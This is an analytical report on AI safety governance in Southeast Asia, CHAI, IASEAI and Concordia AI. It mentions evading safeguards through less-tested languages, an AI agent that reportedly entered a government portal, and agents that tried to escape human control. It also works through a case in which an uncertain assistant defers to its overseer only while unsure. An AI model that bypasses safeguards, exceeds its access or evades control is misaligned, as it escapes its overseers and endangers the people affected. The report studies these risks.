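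Language is another reason, because users can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a language that its developers tested less thoroughly. Anyone with translation software can therefore exploit a weakness in Khmer or Lao, wherever they live. Developers in the region have begun to work on this, for example with a safety filter for Thai text. In November 2024, Singapore's AI safety institute joined its American and British counterparts in their first joint test of models.

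By both arguments, Southeast Asian experts are useful to the countries that build the models, but this gives them little power over what companies build. Chua and colleagues accept this, describing the region's governments as "price takers" in frontier AI, the most capable current systems. They think the region can contribute more on how people use AI systems and how regulators supervise them.

### How the report with Brookings came about

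The report appeared in August 2025. Chua wrote it with Philip Tham, an analyst at AI Safety Asia, and Chinasa Okolo, then a fellow at Brookings. It contains profiles of each of the ten countries in ASEAN at the time, Timor-Leste, which was about to join, and ASEAN itself.

The country profiles began with roundtables on whether governments should worry about existential risks or a whole spectrum of risks. At least one AI policy expert, preferably local, was invited for each country, along with speakers who had an international view. The profiles are built around the panellists' points, with gaps filled from official documents and reports by bodies such as UNESCO and the OECD. Each profile was then sent to the relevant speakers and revised in response to their comments.

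All the participation totals are AI Safety Asia's own counts, and its figures for panellists differ. The main text gives "over 30", the appendix on method gives 29, and the list of speakers, described as exhaustive, has 25 names. Moderators may explain some of the difference. The total of more than 1,000 participants includes people who only listened, and there is no explanation of whether someone who came to three sessions was counted once or three times.

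The claim that all eleven countries were represented means only that someone spoke about each country, not that each government took part. Laos had a specialist from the United Nations Development Programme, and no Lao official is on the list. Judging by their job titles, five of the 25 named speakers were serving officials in the region, from Brunei, Cambodia, the Philippines, Singapore and Timor-Leste. Another five were advisers to AI Safety Asia. The panels were a reasonable way to collect informed opinion quickly, but the organisation was partly consulting people it already worked with.

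Chua and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore each had their own session, while the other eight countries shared three. Civil-society speakers mostly commented on government policy and said little about civil society's own work. Chua and colleagues suggest that there may have been little to report, or that the presence of officials on the panel steered the conversation towards government.

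Letting speakers review the profiles probably removed factual errors, but it also gave officials a chance to tone down criticism of their own governments. The published text still contains criticism of several governments, including that Thailand's policies are too general and that unstructured public consultation in the Philippines could backfire.

The recommendations are less closely tied to the roundtables than the profiles are. According to Appendix A, the panels did not directly discuss the recommendations. The authors developed them afterwards, with the discussions in mind, and stress that speakers did not endorse them. The thousand participants therefore cannot be cited as supporting any of the ten recommendations.

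### Ten recommendations

The authors sort the region's needs by urgency and importance. The top group includes a minimum standard of AI governance for every country, preparation for frontier AI, a regional pool of specialists, compatible national rules and a larger presence in international forums. They then make four recommendations to ASEAN for 2025 to 2028 and six to national governments for 2025 to 2030.

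| | Recommendation | One proposed step |
|---|---|---|
| **ASEAN** | | |
| 1 | Make national rules compatible instead of writing a single framework | A playbook for deciding when one country's safety standard counts as equivalent to another's |
| 2 | Deal pragmatically with outside powers | Agreements with the international network of safety institutes, India's institute and its Chinese counterpart |
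| 3 | Set up formal cooperation on AI safety | Shared records of self-driving accidents and of misdiagnoses by medical AI |
| 4 | Agree on a common position on frontier and catastrophic risks | A special taskforce on those risks |
| **National governments** | | |
| 5 | Begin with cheap measures that bring quick results | Adapting ASEAN's existing guide on AI ethics |
| 6 | Bring frontier AI into safety policy | Periodic risk reviews in areas such as national security and health |
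| 7 | Set priorities by readiness and national strengths | Data-protection and cybersecurity laws first, where a country lacks them |
| 8 | Carry out existing policies and collect better data | Secondments and internships to train specialists |
| 9 | Formalise how decisions on AI safety are made | Rules on conflicts of interest |
| 10 | Do more in international forums | Active work in the committee that drafts global technical standards for AI |

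Several of these are deliberately modest. Brunei offers an example of how the fifth could work. In May 2024, its telecoms authority formed a working group of 25 experts. The group had a draft guide on AI ethics ready for public comment by July, and the authority published the final version in April 2025. The guide's seven principles resemble ASEAN's, so the group did not have to start from scratch. Brunei got a policy quickly and at little cost, but companies do not have to follow it.

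Chua and colleagues propose that Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines lead safety research and that their neighbours adopt what works, because the research is expensive. Britain had announced £100 million for the work, and Singapore had allocated about $37 million to the centre that serves as its safety institute. Laos or Timor-Leste could not pay for anything similar. This division of labour would save money, but a ministry that only adopts tests developed elsewhere still needs someone who can recognise when a test doesn't fit local conditions.

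The first recommendation also serves AI Safety Asia's own interests. To make their rules compatible, governments would need an up-to-date overview of one another's rules. AI Safety Asia recommended its own observatory for this, though it may well be the best tool available.

### AI safety in terms a ministry can use

Chua and colleagues call AI safety a "nebulous" concept. They formally define it in terms of preventing unintended harm, but in the report they interpret it more practically, focusing on institutional readiness, risk management and development goals. Intermediaries do this kind of translation, and it changes the questions a ministry has to consider. Officials in Phnom Penh cannot do much with the question of whether a future system will escape human control, but they can find out whether the country has a data-protection law, whether anyone is in charge of AI policy, and whether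 a chatbot works in Khmer, and they can budget for these things.

The practical reading also makes the report salient, because it connects safety with what each government already cares about. For the Philippines, that is the many outsourced office jobs that AI could replace. Vietnam is most concerned about data protection and cybersecurity because of its difficult geopolitical position, while Malaysia hopes AI will help it become a high-income country. Panellists on Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia reported a growing awareness that safety rules are a condition for developing AI responsibly and need not hold it back, an argument an official can take to a minister who wants growth.

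The drawback is that readiness describes a country's institutions but not the danger they face. The suggested minimum standard could consist of a national AI strategy, voluntary principles and a policy on frontier systems, perhaps with red lines for the most advanced ones. A government could produce all these documents and still have nobody who can judge whether a new model would help someone attack its power grid.

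The report addresses catastrophic risk mostly at the regional level. It rates the risk as highly important but only moderately urgent for Southeast Asia, and acknowledges that a United Nations expert panel considered it very urgent for the world. It argues that governments without basic digital laws should pass those first, and that ASEAN can meanwhile monitor catastrophic risks for the whole region. Eleven small teams watching the same few American and Chinese companies would waste scarce staff, and a common position would have more influence abroad than eleven separate ones.

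A proposed Southeast Asia Frontier AI and Emergency Risk taskforce, or SAFER, would do this work. Its members would monitor advanced AI, run scenario exercises with governments and send experts to international standards bodies. To avoid a permanent bureaucracy, under the proposal the taskforce could end or merge into ASEAN's existing working group after a set period unless member states renewed it by consensus. Money could come from Japanese and European Union funds.

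The proposal's weak point is that renewing the taskforce would require consensus within ASEAN, so any one member could let it lapse. The paper acknowledges that consensus is slow and mentions a fallback, "ASEAN Minus X", under which willing members go ahead without the rest. ASEAN uses it for economic agreements, and the paper proposes extending it to AI safety. Even then, national agencies would have to respond to an emergency, and they would be poorly prepared if they had left the subject to a regional body. The paper's sixth recommendation, that every government train civil servants in frontier risks, partly guards against this. But the paper also proposes relieving those governments of work on the subject, and a busy ministry will find it easier to accept that than to train its staff.

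They support their ranking with a poll of roundtable participants, close to 70 per cent of whom wanted governments to focus on societal risks over existential ones. The poll helps show what an interested audience in the region will accept, but it is poor evidence of how urgent the risks are, since the respondents had chosen to attend and many were students or worked in other fields. Later events have supported their decision to put frontier AI in their top group. In 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the Australian government's health-statistics portal, and Southeast Asian governments are no less exposed than Australia's was. The regional taskforce intended to monitor such incidents was still only a proposal at the time.

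AI Safety Asia does not seem to consider catastrophe a remote concern. In its description of RAISE SEA, the Paris Peace Forum says the organisation is "urgently" building a safety community in Asia in response to "exponentially accelerating AI risks". The report uses calmer language, probably to suit ministries. That is sensible if it gets an official to read on, but someone who reads only the report may not realise how worried its publishers are.

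### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

While AI Safety Asia was holding its roundtables, Malaysia was preparing a regional AI safety network, which it had made a priority of its 2025 ASEAN chairmanship. According to *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), a press release from the Malaysian government agency MyDIGITAL, ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the project in Bangkok in January 2025. A centre that the agency hosts in collaboration with the World Economic Forum then carried out a feasibility study and consulted the member states.

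On 26 July 2025, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, told a conference in Shanghai that the bloc was setting up the ASEAN AI Safety Network (Anuar, 2025, *ASEAN To Establish AI Safety Initiative*). In August he expected leaders to endorse it in October and the first activities to begin by early 2026 (The Sun, 2025, *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit*). The leaders endorsed it on schedule, adopting a declaration in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October that opens by reaffirming a shared interest in both unlocking AI's potential and reducing its risks (ASEAN, 2025).

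The declaration gives the network few powers. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, a summary for civil-society groups, describes it as voluntary and non-binding. The network's staff are to share knowledge, coordinate research, help governments develop safeguards and support two existing groups, the regular meeting of senior digital officials and the Singapore-led working group. They will not be able to require companies to submit models for testing or governments to adopt standards. ASEAN usually works this way, and governments as different as Singapore's and Myanmar's are unlikely to have agreed to anything stricter.

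The leaders did not decide how to fund the network. They asked ministers to work out an operating framework and a "sustainable funding model", and asked Malaysia to draft a proposal. In January 2026 the digital ministers met in Hanoi and endorsed the declaration, and Malaysia's Gobind Singh Deo announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur. His statement, as reported in The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026), covered the network's purposes but not its budget or staff.

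After that the timetable slipped. In December 2025, the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) forecast a launch at some point in 2026. On 18 July 2026, well after the "early 2026" first forecast, Kao (2026) promised in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* that the network would be "formally established within this year". The next ASEAN summit, in Manila in November, was an obvious occasion to launch it. VietnamPlus' *49th ASEAN Summit highlights action-oriented regional cooperation* (2026), which covers Kao's press conference after the summit, reports that leaders adopted or noted 117 documents but does not mention the network. Kao may have left it out for lack of time. As of early December, it is unclear whether the network has formally opened, who works for it and who funds it.

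In Manila, the leaders adopted a declaration on helping small businesses use AI. Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth* lists affordable tools, better connections and AI literacy among the declaration's aims, with voluntary frameworks for governance. Safety came up more directly in ASEAN's meeting with Japan, where the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, highlighted the launch of a Japan-ASEAN AI Safety and Security Partnership, according to Daily Tribune's *Japan pledges stronger ASEAN ties on security, trade, AI* (2026). It is not yet clear how the partnership will fit with the network.

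Malaysia has moved faster at home, where in 2026 it launched AI Malaysia Berhad, a company under the digital ministry that coordinates national AI policy, and announced a Malaysian AI Safety Institute to test systems, including through simulated attacks (Lowyat.NET's *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*). If the institute starts operating, it could give the regional secretariat technical colleagues in the same country, but it could also take the money and specialists that the secretariat needs.

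### Civil society on paper and in practice

The declaration gives civil-society groups a formal place in the network. CADE quotes a passage that lists them as partners alongside academia, industry and foreign governments, and concludes that they are meant to contribute to policy, not just observe. Two days after the summit, however, the Malaysian government drew up its own list of expected partners. MyDIGITAL mentions foreign governments, international organisations, industry leaders and academia, but not civil society. The omission may have been an oversight, but Malaysia will host the secretariat and was drafting its rules.

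The outside organisations that have taken part so far are mostly large. The World Economic Forum is a partner in the centre that did the feasibility study. Gonzalez's *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region* illustrates the news of the network with a photograph of Malaysian officials beside a regional vice-president of Microsoft and an executive of the Forum. The photograph shows that they were present, but it is weak evidence of influence.

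The ASEAN Foundation has even closer access. In February 2026, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, it published a survey of the region's digital policies developed with ASEAN's senior digital officials, the group that the safety network is to support. Vietnam Investment Review's *ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* (2026) puts the wider programme's reach at more than five million people. AI Safety Asia has nothing on that scale. A small non-profit can cite the declaration when asking for a seat, but CADE's account mentions no obligation for the secretariat to offer one.

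Chua and colleagues are relaxed about the companies' presence. They count cooperation with large technology firms as part of the Southeast Asian approach, in contrast to the European Union's wariness, and cite Google's help with a policy and training centre in Malaysia. But they also ask for rules on conflicts of interest. Such rules would be important in a network whose budget is still undecided, because a company that pays for a regulator's training can also influence which risks the regulator worries about.

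### Can AI Safety Asia claim any influence on the network?

Brookings' *AI safety governance in Southeast Asia* (2025) cannot have given Malaysia the idea for the network. Digital ministers had endorsed the project seven months before the report was published, and Kao had announced it in Shanghai one month before. The report dates the launch discussion to 28 August, when the October endorsement was already scheduled. It attributes the network to Malaysia, calls it a good first step and says it needs "greater thought".

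An opinion article by Chua and two co-authors, which Chua and colleagues partly reprint in an appendix, is a more interesting candidate. It proposes that Malaysia use its year as ASEAN chair to create an "ASEAN AI Safety Network", the name the leaders later adopted. The article is dated only 2025, so it could have appeared before the ministers met in Bangkok or long after. Even if it came out on New Year's Day, ministers endorsed the project that same month, and officials would normally have finished the preparatory papers by then. The writers were more likely supporting a plan they had heard about.

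People from AI Safety Asia may have talked privately to Malaysian officials in late 2024, when the organisation held three of its roundtables, on Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore. There is no public record of this, and the roundtables offer little evidence for it. The session on Malaysia and Thailand took place in January 2025, the month of the endorsement, and none of its five listed speakers was a serving Malaysian official.

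The report could still have influenced the text of the declaration, which officials could have changed between August and October. If they had used the report, the declaration would probably include some of its more unusual proposals, such as the SAFER taskforce, a common position on catastrophic risk, or red lines for very advanced systems. None of these is in CADE's summary, which lists the dangers as misinformation, fraud, cross-border harm and uneven technical capacity. The report and the declaration both emphasise training, research and respect for national differences, but the drafters could have taken these themes from ASEAN's 2024 ethics guide or its March 2025 roadmap for responsible AI, which the American government's aid agency helped to develop.

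Later events have followed AI Safety Asia's plans only loosely. In the reprinted article, Chua and co-authors wanted the Philippines to spend its year as chair, 2026, on training people to govern AI, and Singapore to end the sequence in 2027 with a regional declaration on AI governance and a roadmap to 2030. The Philippines focused on small businesses instead. In June 2026, Singapore's Josephine Teo set out wider use of AI and easier movement of data between countries as the priorities for the coming year (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). Singapore has not yet begun its year as chair, so a governance declaration could still follow.

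AI Safety Asia's clearest asset is its contact with particular officials. Wan Sie Lee, the Singaporean official on its Delhi panel, had already spoken at the roundtable on Singapore in November 2024 and at the report's launch the following August. Singapore leads the ASEAN working group that the network is meant to support. If ministers are still deciding what the secretariat will do, someone in Lee's position could present one of the report's proposals to them. A shared log of AI accidents would be easier for eleven governments to accept than a taskforce on catastrophe.

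## The Center for Human-Compatible AI and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), AI Safety Asia's partner in Delhi, began with research and started meeting governments later, whereas AI Safety Asia began as a convener and brings in outside technical experts. The University of California, Berkeley, launched CHAI in August 2016 under Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, with a founding grant from Open Philanthropy. CHAI (2022) listed branches at Michigan and Cornell, and described its aim as AI that people can control even when it makes decisions at least as well as they do.

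### A machine that is unsure what people want

AI systems are usually designed to pursue an objective that their designers have written down. The designers may leave something out, and a more capable system will pursue the faulty objective more effectively. When the centre opened, Russell said that having designers specify a robot's values "would probably be a disaster", according to Popular Science's *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots*. He wanted robots to learn what matters to people by observing them. CHAI later wrote, in a description of its research that Longterm Wiki reproduces, that AI systems should be uncertain of their objectives and defer to people because of that uncertainty.

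An example shows why uncertainty leads to deference. An AI assistant manages an official's diary and is considering whether to cancel a weekly meeting. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that she would be glad to skip the meeting, in which case cancelling is worth 10 points to her. If she needs the meeting, cancelling leaves her 20 points worse off.

- If the assistant cancels without asking, the expected result is (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 20) = −2.
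- If it leaves the meeting alone, the result is 0.
- If it asks first, it cancels only when she agrees. Interrupting her costs 1 point, so the expected result is (0.6 × 10) − 1 = 5.

The assistant therefore asks. If it had been certain that she disliked the meeting, it would have cancelled the meeting at once, expecting 10 points from cancelling and 9 from asking. With these numbers, asking is better as long as the assistant is less than 95 per cent sure that she dislikes the meeting.

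The assistant can also learn by watching her. Suppose she skips an unwanted meeting three times out of four, but a useful one only once in four. After one absence, the assistant puts the probability that the meeting is unwanted at 82 per cent, and after two at 93 per cent, so it still asks her. A third absence raises the probability to 98 per cent, and the assistant cancels the meeting without asking.

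A weakness of this design is that the assistant has less reason to ask an official who makes mistakes. If the official gives the wrong answer one time in five, an assistant that is 90 per cent sure can expect 7 points from acting and only 5.8 from asking, compared with 8 from asking a reliable official. A machine of this kind defers to people only as far as it estimates their judgement to be reliable, and if it starts out wrongly certain, it never asks. One of CHAI's research topics is learning from imperfect human instructions.

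### Does the demand for proof follow?

Russell's best-known policy demand is that developers show their systems are safe before releasing them. At a 2023 meeting of Chinese and Western scientists that CHAI helped organise, he said developers who could not do this "cannot build or deploy their systems" (CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*).

*Progress Report* (Russell, 2023), the centre's annual account of its work, gives the technical reason. Engineers train a large language model rather than designing it as they would a bridge. Nobody knows the principles by which it then does its task, so good performance in tests does not guarantee good performance elsewhere. CHAI researchers demonstrated the problem by beating a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, using a strategy that no human player would have fallen for.

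The demand and the diary example both reflect the fear that a machine will competently pursue the wrong goal, and the hope that developers can prove a system safe. A mathematician can work out when the diary assistant will defer, but nobody can yet do the same for a network with trillions of parameters. If developers could build powerful systems on CHAI's principles, they would have a better chance of proving them safe.

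The question of who should carry the burden of proof is separate from CHAI's research. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026) summarises a webinar for IASEAI in which Russell argued that developers should carry it, mainly by analogy with aviation and other regulated industries. AI Safety Asia argued the same way after its Delhi session. Someone who expected CHAI's research to fail could accept this argument, and a company could build machines that defer to people and still oppose licensing. CHAI's design would not automatically qualify for a licence either, because a neural network trained to behave as if it were uncertain would be as opaque as any other.

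"Proof" also has two meanings here. A mathematical proof covers every case its assumptions allow, whereas regulators of medicines accept statistical evidence from trials. Russell's analogies mostly concern statistical evidence, but the worst risks would require something closer to mathematical proof. According to Stellar Moments, Russell suggested that society might tolerate an AI system impersonating a person once a month, but that the limit for human extinction should be perhaps one chance in 100 million per year. No trial could confirm a figure that low, because testers would have to wait 100 million years, on average, to see one failure. They would have to show from the way the system is built that it meets the limit, and Russell doubts that this is possible with the present method of training giant networks.

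Companies object that nobody knows how to meet a numerical limit on risk. Russell replies that this excuse would not work for a nuclear power station. The reply is fair, but a ministry that adopts the rule should understand that requiring proof of compliance amounts to banning the most capable systems until someone can produce that proof.

In the same webinar, Russell argued for liability, which would not need such a proof. A company that has to pay for harm buys insurance, and its insurer insists on safety procedures. American insurers set up Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies electrical products, after early household wiring caused fires and electrocutions. This could work for many ordinary harms, but it is much weaker against the catastrophes that worry Russell most, because neither the company nor its insurer could pay for one.

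### From Berkeley to Downing Street

CHAI held its first government-funded workshop in Berkeley in October 2022, with money from the US National Science Foundation. The 51 attendees, most of them technical experts, met to draft a research agenda, and a few government representatives joined them. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and governments began to look for people who could explain it.

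Russell's list of meetings for the first half of 2023 includes a Foreign Office consultation on existential risk in January, a meeting at 10 Downing Street in March, and three meetings with senators' staff in Washington on one day in April. Russell also met Josephine Teo, then Singapore's minister for communications and information. At the OECD, Russell co-chaired an expert group on the future of AI and met officials several times about revising the organisation's definition of AI. Russell also belonged to a UNESCO group on putting AI principles into practice and was due to give the keynote at a UNESCO ministerial meeting on education in May.

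In most of these meetings, which CHAI had not convened, governments were consulting a scientist. The list is good evidence of access but little evidence of results. The report claims one large result, that Russell was "instrumental" in having recommender systems, the software that selects what people see online, classed as high-risk in the European Union's AI Act. The European Parliament adopted such a clause for the largest social media platforms in its 2023 draft, but the final 2024 law omits it.

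### An association with members

IASEAI is open to researchers and campaigners who cannot join a university centre or help set its policy. CDAC Network, a humanitarian group that is now an affiliate, traces the association's origins to the period after the Bletchley summit, when cooperation between governments was losing momentum. A steering committee under Russell began work in May 2024 to create a worldwide civil-society voice for safe and ethical AI. The association became a legal non-profit that November.

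According to Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, IASEAI's steering committee has included Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Francesca Rossi of IBM. IASEAI accepts no corporate gifts, according to Stellar Moments, but it lets people from large technology companies help shape it.

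A Council now develops the association's policies and advises on its community, research, policy and education work. CDAC's director, Helen McElhinney, sits on the Community Committee with Rossi, Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, and Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face. McElhinney also chairs a working group on people's right to know when an AI system is shaping decisions about them.

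Stellar Moments reports that the Council chose its goals for 2026 from about 50 proposals. The policy goals include privacy for conversations with AI, protection of children from emotional dependence on chatbots, limits on autonomous weapons, and red lines that developers would have to prove they respect before release. The association is also seeking formal standing with the United Nations, UNESCO and ISO, the international standards body. Liaison status at ISO may be the most useful, because it would let IASEAI's experts comment on technical standards while committees are still writing them.

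CDAC puts the association's membership at more than 2,000. Stellar Moments reports 136 affiliated organisations in over 100 countries. Hardly any country would then have more than one or two, so the number of countries probably refers to individual members. The affiliates include Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and ICT4Peace, a foundation that was already a CHAI partner.

### Two conferences in Paris

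IASEAI held its first conference on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the OECD's headquarters in Paris, days before the governments' AI summit in the same city. Attendance was free but by invitation. Applicants had to send a statement of interest or an abstract of a talk or poster (Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*). CDAC, which took part, reports thousands of participants. Most of them probably watched the livestream, since thousands would be a lot for an invitation-only event in a conference centre.

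The programme had more than 40 talks. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025) listed its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, among the speakers. On the second day, in the same building, the OECD launched the reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process, which Cormann recommended in Delhi a year later. Amandeep Singh Gill, the United Nations envoy on technology, spoke about global governance.

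Benjamin Hilton, of what was then Britain's AI Safety Institute, gave a talk on safety cases, according to SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025). In high-risk industries, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. This is close to what Russell wants from developers, except that an assessor can accept a strong argument without a mathematical guarantee.

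The speakers disagreed about the main danger. Alistair Knott's *What happened at the Paris AI Summit* records that the economist Joseph Stiglitz thought AI's chief problems were political, because companies' interests differ from society's. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute wanted governments to prevent artificial general intelligence altogether, while Kate Crawford spoke about energy use. IASEAI's programme gave time both to people worried about extinction and to people worried about present harms, two groups that often meet separately.

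An AI system usually serves many people who want different things, a problem that the diary example leaves out but some of the research addressed. Evi Micha examined the standard statistical model that developers use to turn people's choices between two answers into a score for training. She showed that it breaks basic principles for combining preferences fairly, and proposed replacements (Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*). Her talk was about building such systems, but it also matters to governments, because someone has to decide how much each person's preferences count.

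Two attendees complained about who was missing. Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) said the conference had mainly brought together people already committed to AI safety, and that the debate needed sceptics of regulation. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association* noted that governments and AI vendors attended but businesses that buy AI did not, even though these customers could insist on safer products.

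The second conference ran from 24 to 26 February 2026 at UNESCO House (Werner (2026), in *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI’26*). Russell had promoted it in Delhi four days before it opened. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reported that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended. UNESCO co-hosted the event, where Russell told the audience that the behaviour of current systems, including agents that tried to escape human control, was sending "flashing warning signals" to policymakers (The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026)).

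By then IASEAI's conference was run more like an academic one. Authors submitted papers for peer review, and AAAI Press, the publishing arm of an established scientific society for AI, handled the proceedings. Accepted papers could run to ten pages, plus references, and each received a permanent identifier so that researchers could find and cite it. Because peer review can be strict or lenient, the rejection rate would be a better guide to how selective the conference was than the use of peer review alone.

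Accounts of the second conference mention fewer serving officials than accounts of the first. The Gentle Light's *AI safety in Paris raised questions about global governance* reports that the United States sent no meaningful delegation. As co-host, UNESCO provided a building and a prestigious name, but it could not make governments send anyone with authority to negotiate.

### The call to action of 2025

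At the end of its first conference, IASEAI issued a ten-point call to action for lawmakers, academics and the public. The Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto writes that the points came out of the research and discussions at the event. The organisers probably arrived with a draft, since two days is a short time to turn 40 talks into ten points.

According to summaries of the call, IASEAI demanded recognition of how significant recent advances in AI are, prevention of the institutional and social disruption that AI could cause, more publicly funded research, global cooperation, and binding safety standards.

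Governments met the easiest demand within four days. The Paris summit statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, opens by calling the rapid development of AI "a major paradigm shift". The priorities quoted by Business Standard (2025) include stronger international cooperation and a positive effect on the future of work. The priority on work partly overlaps with IASEAI's demand on disruption, although it expresses a hope rather than setting out a safeguard. None of the quoted priorities concerns public money for research. IASEAI can take little credit for the overlaps, because diplomats would have settled most of the text before the conference began.

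The summit made no progress on binding standards. Knott found nothing concrete on safety in the statement, which did not mention the International AI Safety Report. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* adds that the programme included no follow-up with the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris. A year later, the Delhi declaration again relied on voluntary measures. The European Union has binding rules in its AI Act, but it adopted them before IASEAI existed as a legal body.

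Governments have done more on research. Singapore held its second scientific exchange on AI safety in May 2026, and Malaysia announced a safety institute. Both steps fit IASEAI's call, but the governments had their own reasons for taking them. Knott, who attended the Paris events, asked how anything said at the side events could influence the agreements that leaders signed. IASEAI has found good venues for presenting its views, but no government appears to have cited its call as the reason for a policy.

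### The same people in both organisations

Russell directs CHAI and is president of IASEAI. Mark Nitzberg has been executive director of CHAI since February 2017 and interim executive director of IASEAI since October 2024, a month before it became a legal entity (The Org's *Mark Nitzberg*). Surf Wiki lists three members of IASEAI's board, Russell, Nitzberg and Amir Banifatemi, so two of the three listed members also run CHAI.

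The two organisations have other links. CHAI's 2023 report listed Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar on IASEAI's steering committee, as an affiliate. Another committee member, Bart Selman, works at Cornell, where CHAI has a branch. Anca Dragan, who gave a keynote in 2025 as head of AI safety at Google DeepMind, is a Berkeley professor who has published with Russell.

CHAI gives the association academic standing and experienced leaders, which a new non-profit could not have acquired in a few months. It also brought contacts at the OECD and UNESCO. Russell was already advising both by 2023, and they later provided the venues for the two conferences. Those ties probably helped, although Bengio and other steering committee members had connections of their own.

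In return, IASEAI lets CHAI's leaders speak on behalf of its members. The president of an association with 2,000 members has a better claim to a minister's time than a lone professor who wants companies to prove their systems safe, and can adopt a policy position without involving the university. Russell has used both titles together, for instance when he signed a declaration on AI published by The Elders, a group of former world leaders.

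The drawback is that endorsements from CHAI and IASEAI may amount to only one independent endorsement, because some of the same people belong to both. CHAI helped to organise the 2025 call for AI red lines, and IASEAI made red lines a policy priority for 2026. In Delhi, AI Safety Asia credited both as partners in its crisis session, and Russell could have represented either. Russell's title at IASEAI is "president pro tempore" and Nitzberg's is still "interim", which suggests that they expect others to take over. Leaders from outside Berkeley would make the association's support more useful to CHAI.

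### Can a scholarly association take sides?

IASEAI aims both to promote research and to shape policy, according to Purdue University's *The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. One objection is that trying to shape policy damages the research. Researchers who find that a danger is smaller than people feared may doubt that the association's reviewers will be fair. If they send their work elsewhere, the association's published papers will underrepresent such findings even if every reviewer is honest, and a ministry reading those papers will get a distorted picture of the risks.

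The usual reply is that respectable professions do the same. Russell draws a comparison with the American Medical Association, which forbids doctors to take part in executions. IASEAI is considering a similar rule for its members on lethal autonomous weapons. The comparison suits that rule, which would restrict members' own conduct and rests on professional ethics. It is less apt for a demand that companies prove their systems safe, because that demand restricts other people and depends on disputed estimates of risk.

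National academies are closer to what IASEAI does. Britain's four academies issued a joint position on AI safety for the Bletchley summit and promised to champion safe development (Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*). But academies elect fellows for their research, not their views on AI policy, whereas people join IASEAI because they already care about safe and ethical AI. Agreement among its members is therefore weak evidence of opinion in the field as a whole. According to Knott, Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called AI regulation "medieval" at another conference in Paris the same week.

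The range of people IASEAI attracts is a partial answer. Stiglitz, Mitchell and an AI safety researcher at Google all support some form of control for different reasons, so their agreement carries more weight than agreement among people who share one theory of catastrophe. That range still leaves out people who want less regulation.

Pielke objected to advocates who disguise a cause as pure science, and IASEAI is open about its cause. The risk is greater when one person moves from evidence to advocacy in a single speech. According to *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, by the campaign group PauseAI, Russell told members of the European Parliament that "most experts" put the chance of human extinction at between 10 and 50 per cent if companies build a superintelligence. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers by the project AI Impacts found a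 median estimate of 5 per cent for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The survey did not ask respondents to assume superintelligence, so the two figures do not strictly conflict, but a legislator who later came across the lower one might trust the next claim less.

Medical societies survive such moments because other institutions, such as drug regulators and independent journals, check the evidence behind their positions. AI safety has fewer such institutions. IASEAI could partly compensate by keeping the people who choose its papers separate from those who write its policy, and by publishing members' dissents alongside its positions.

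## Concordia AI in China

An intermediary in China has far less freedom than IASEAI, which can criticise a government or demand binding rules without permission. Most domestic non-profits need a state body's sponsorship to register. Under a law in force since 2017, a foreign non-profit must either register with the police and work under a Chinese supervising body, or run temporary activities with a Chinese partner. It may not raise money in mainland China or take part in political activities. Concordia AI works within these limits as a social enterprise, an organisation that pursues a public purpose through business.

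Brian Tse, a former investment banker at J.P. Morgan, is Concordia's founder and chief executive. Singapore Conference on AI's *Brian Tse* (2025) describes Concordia as based in Beijing. The profile *Brian Tse* by GovAI, a British research centre, also lists an office in Singapore, where the Chinese rules on non-profits do not apply. Kwan Yee Ng, a senior manager, manages Concordia's work with the United Nations, the AI summits and track-two dialogues, and previously worked with the foreign-policy scholar Wang Jisi at Peking University (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*). She also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

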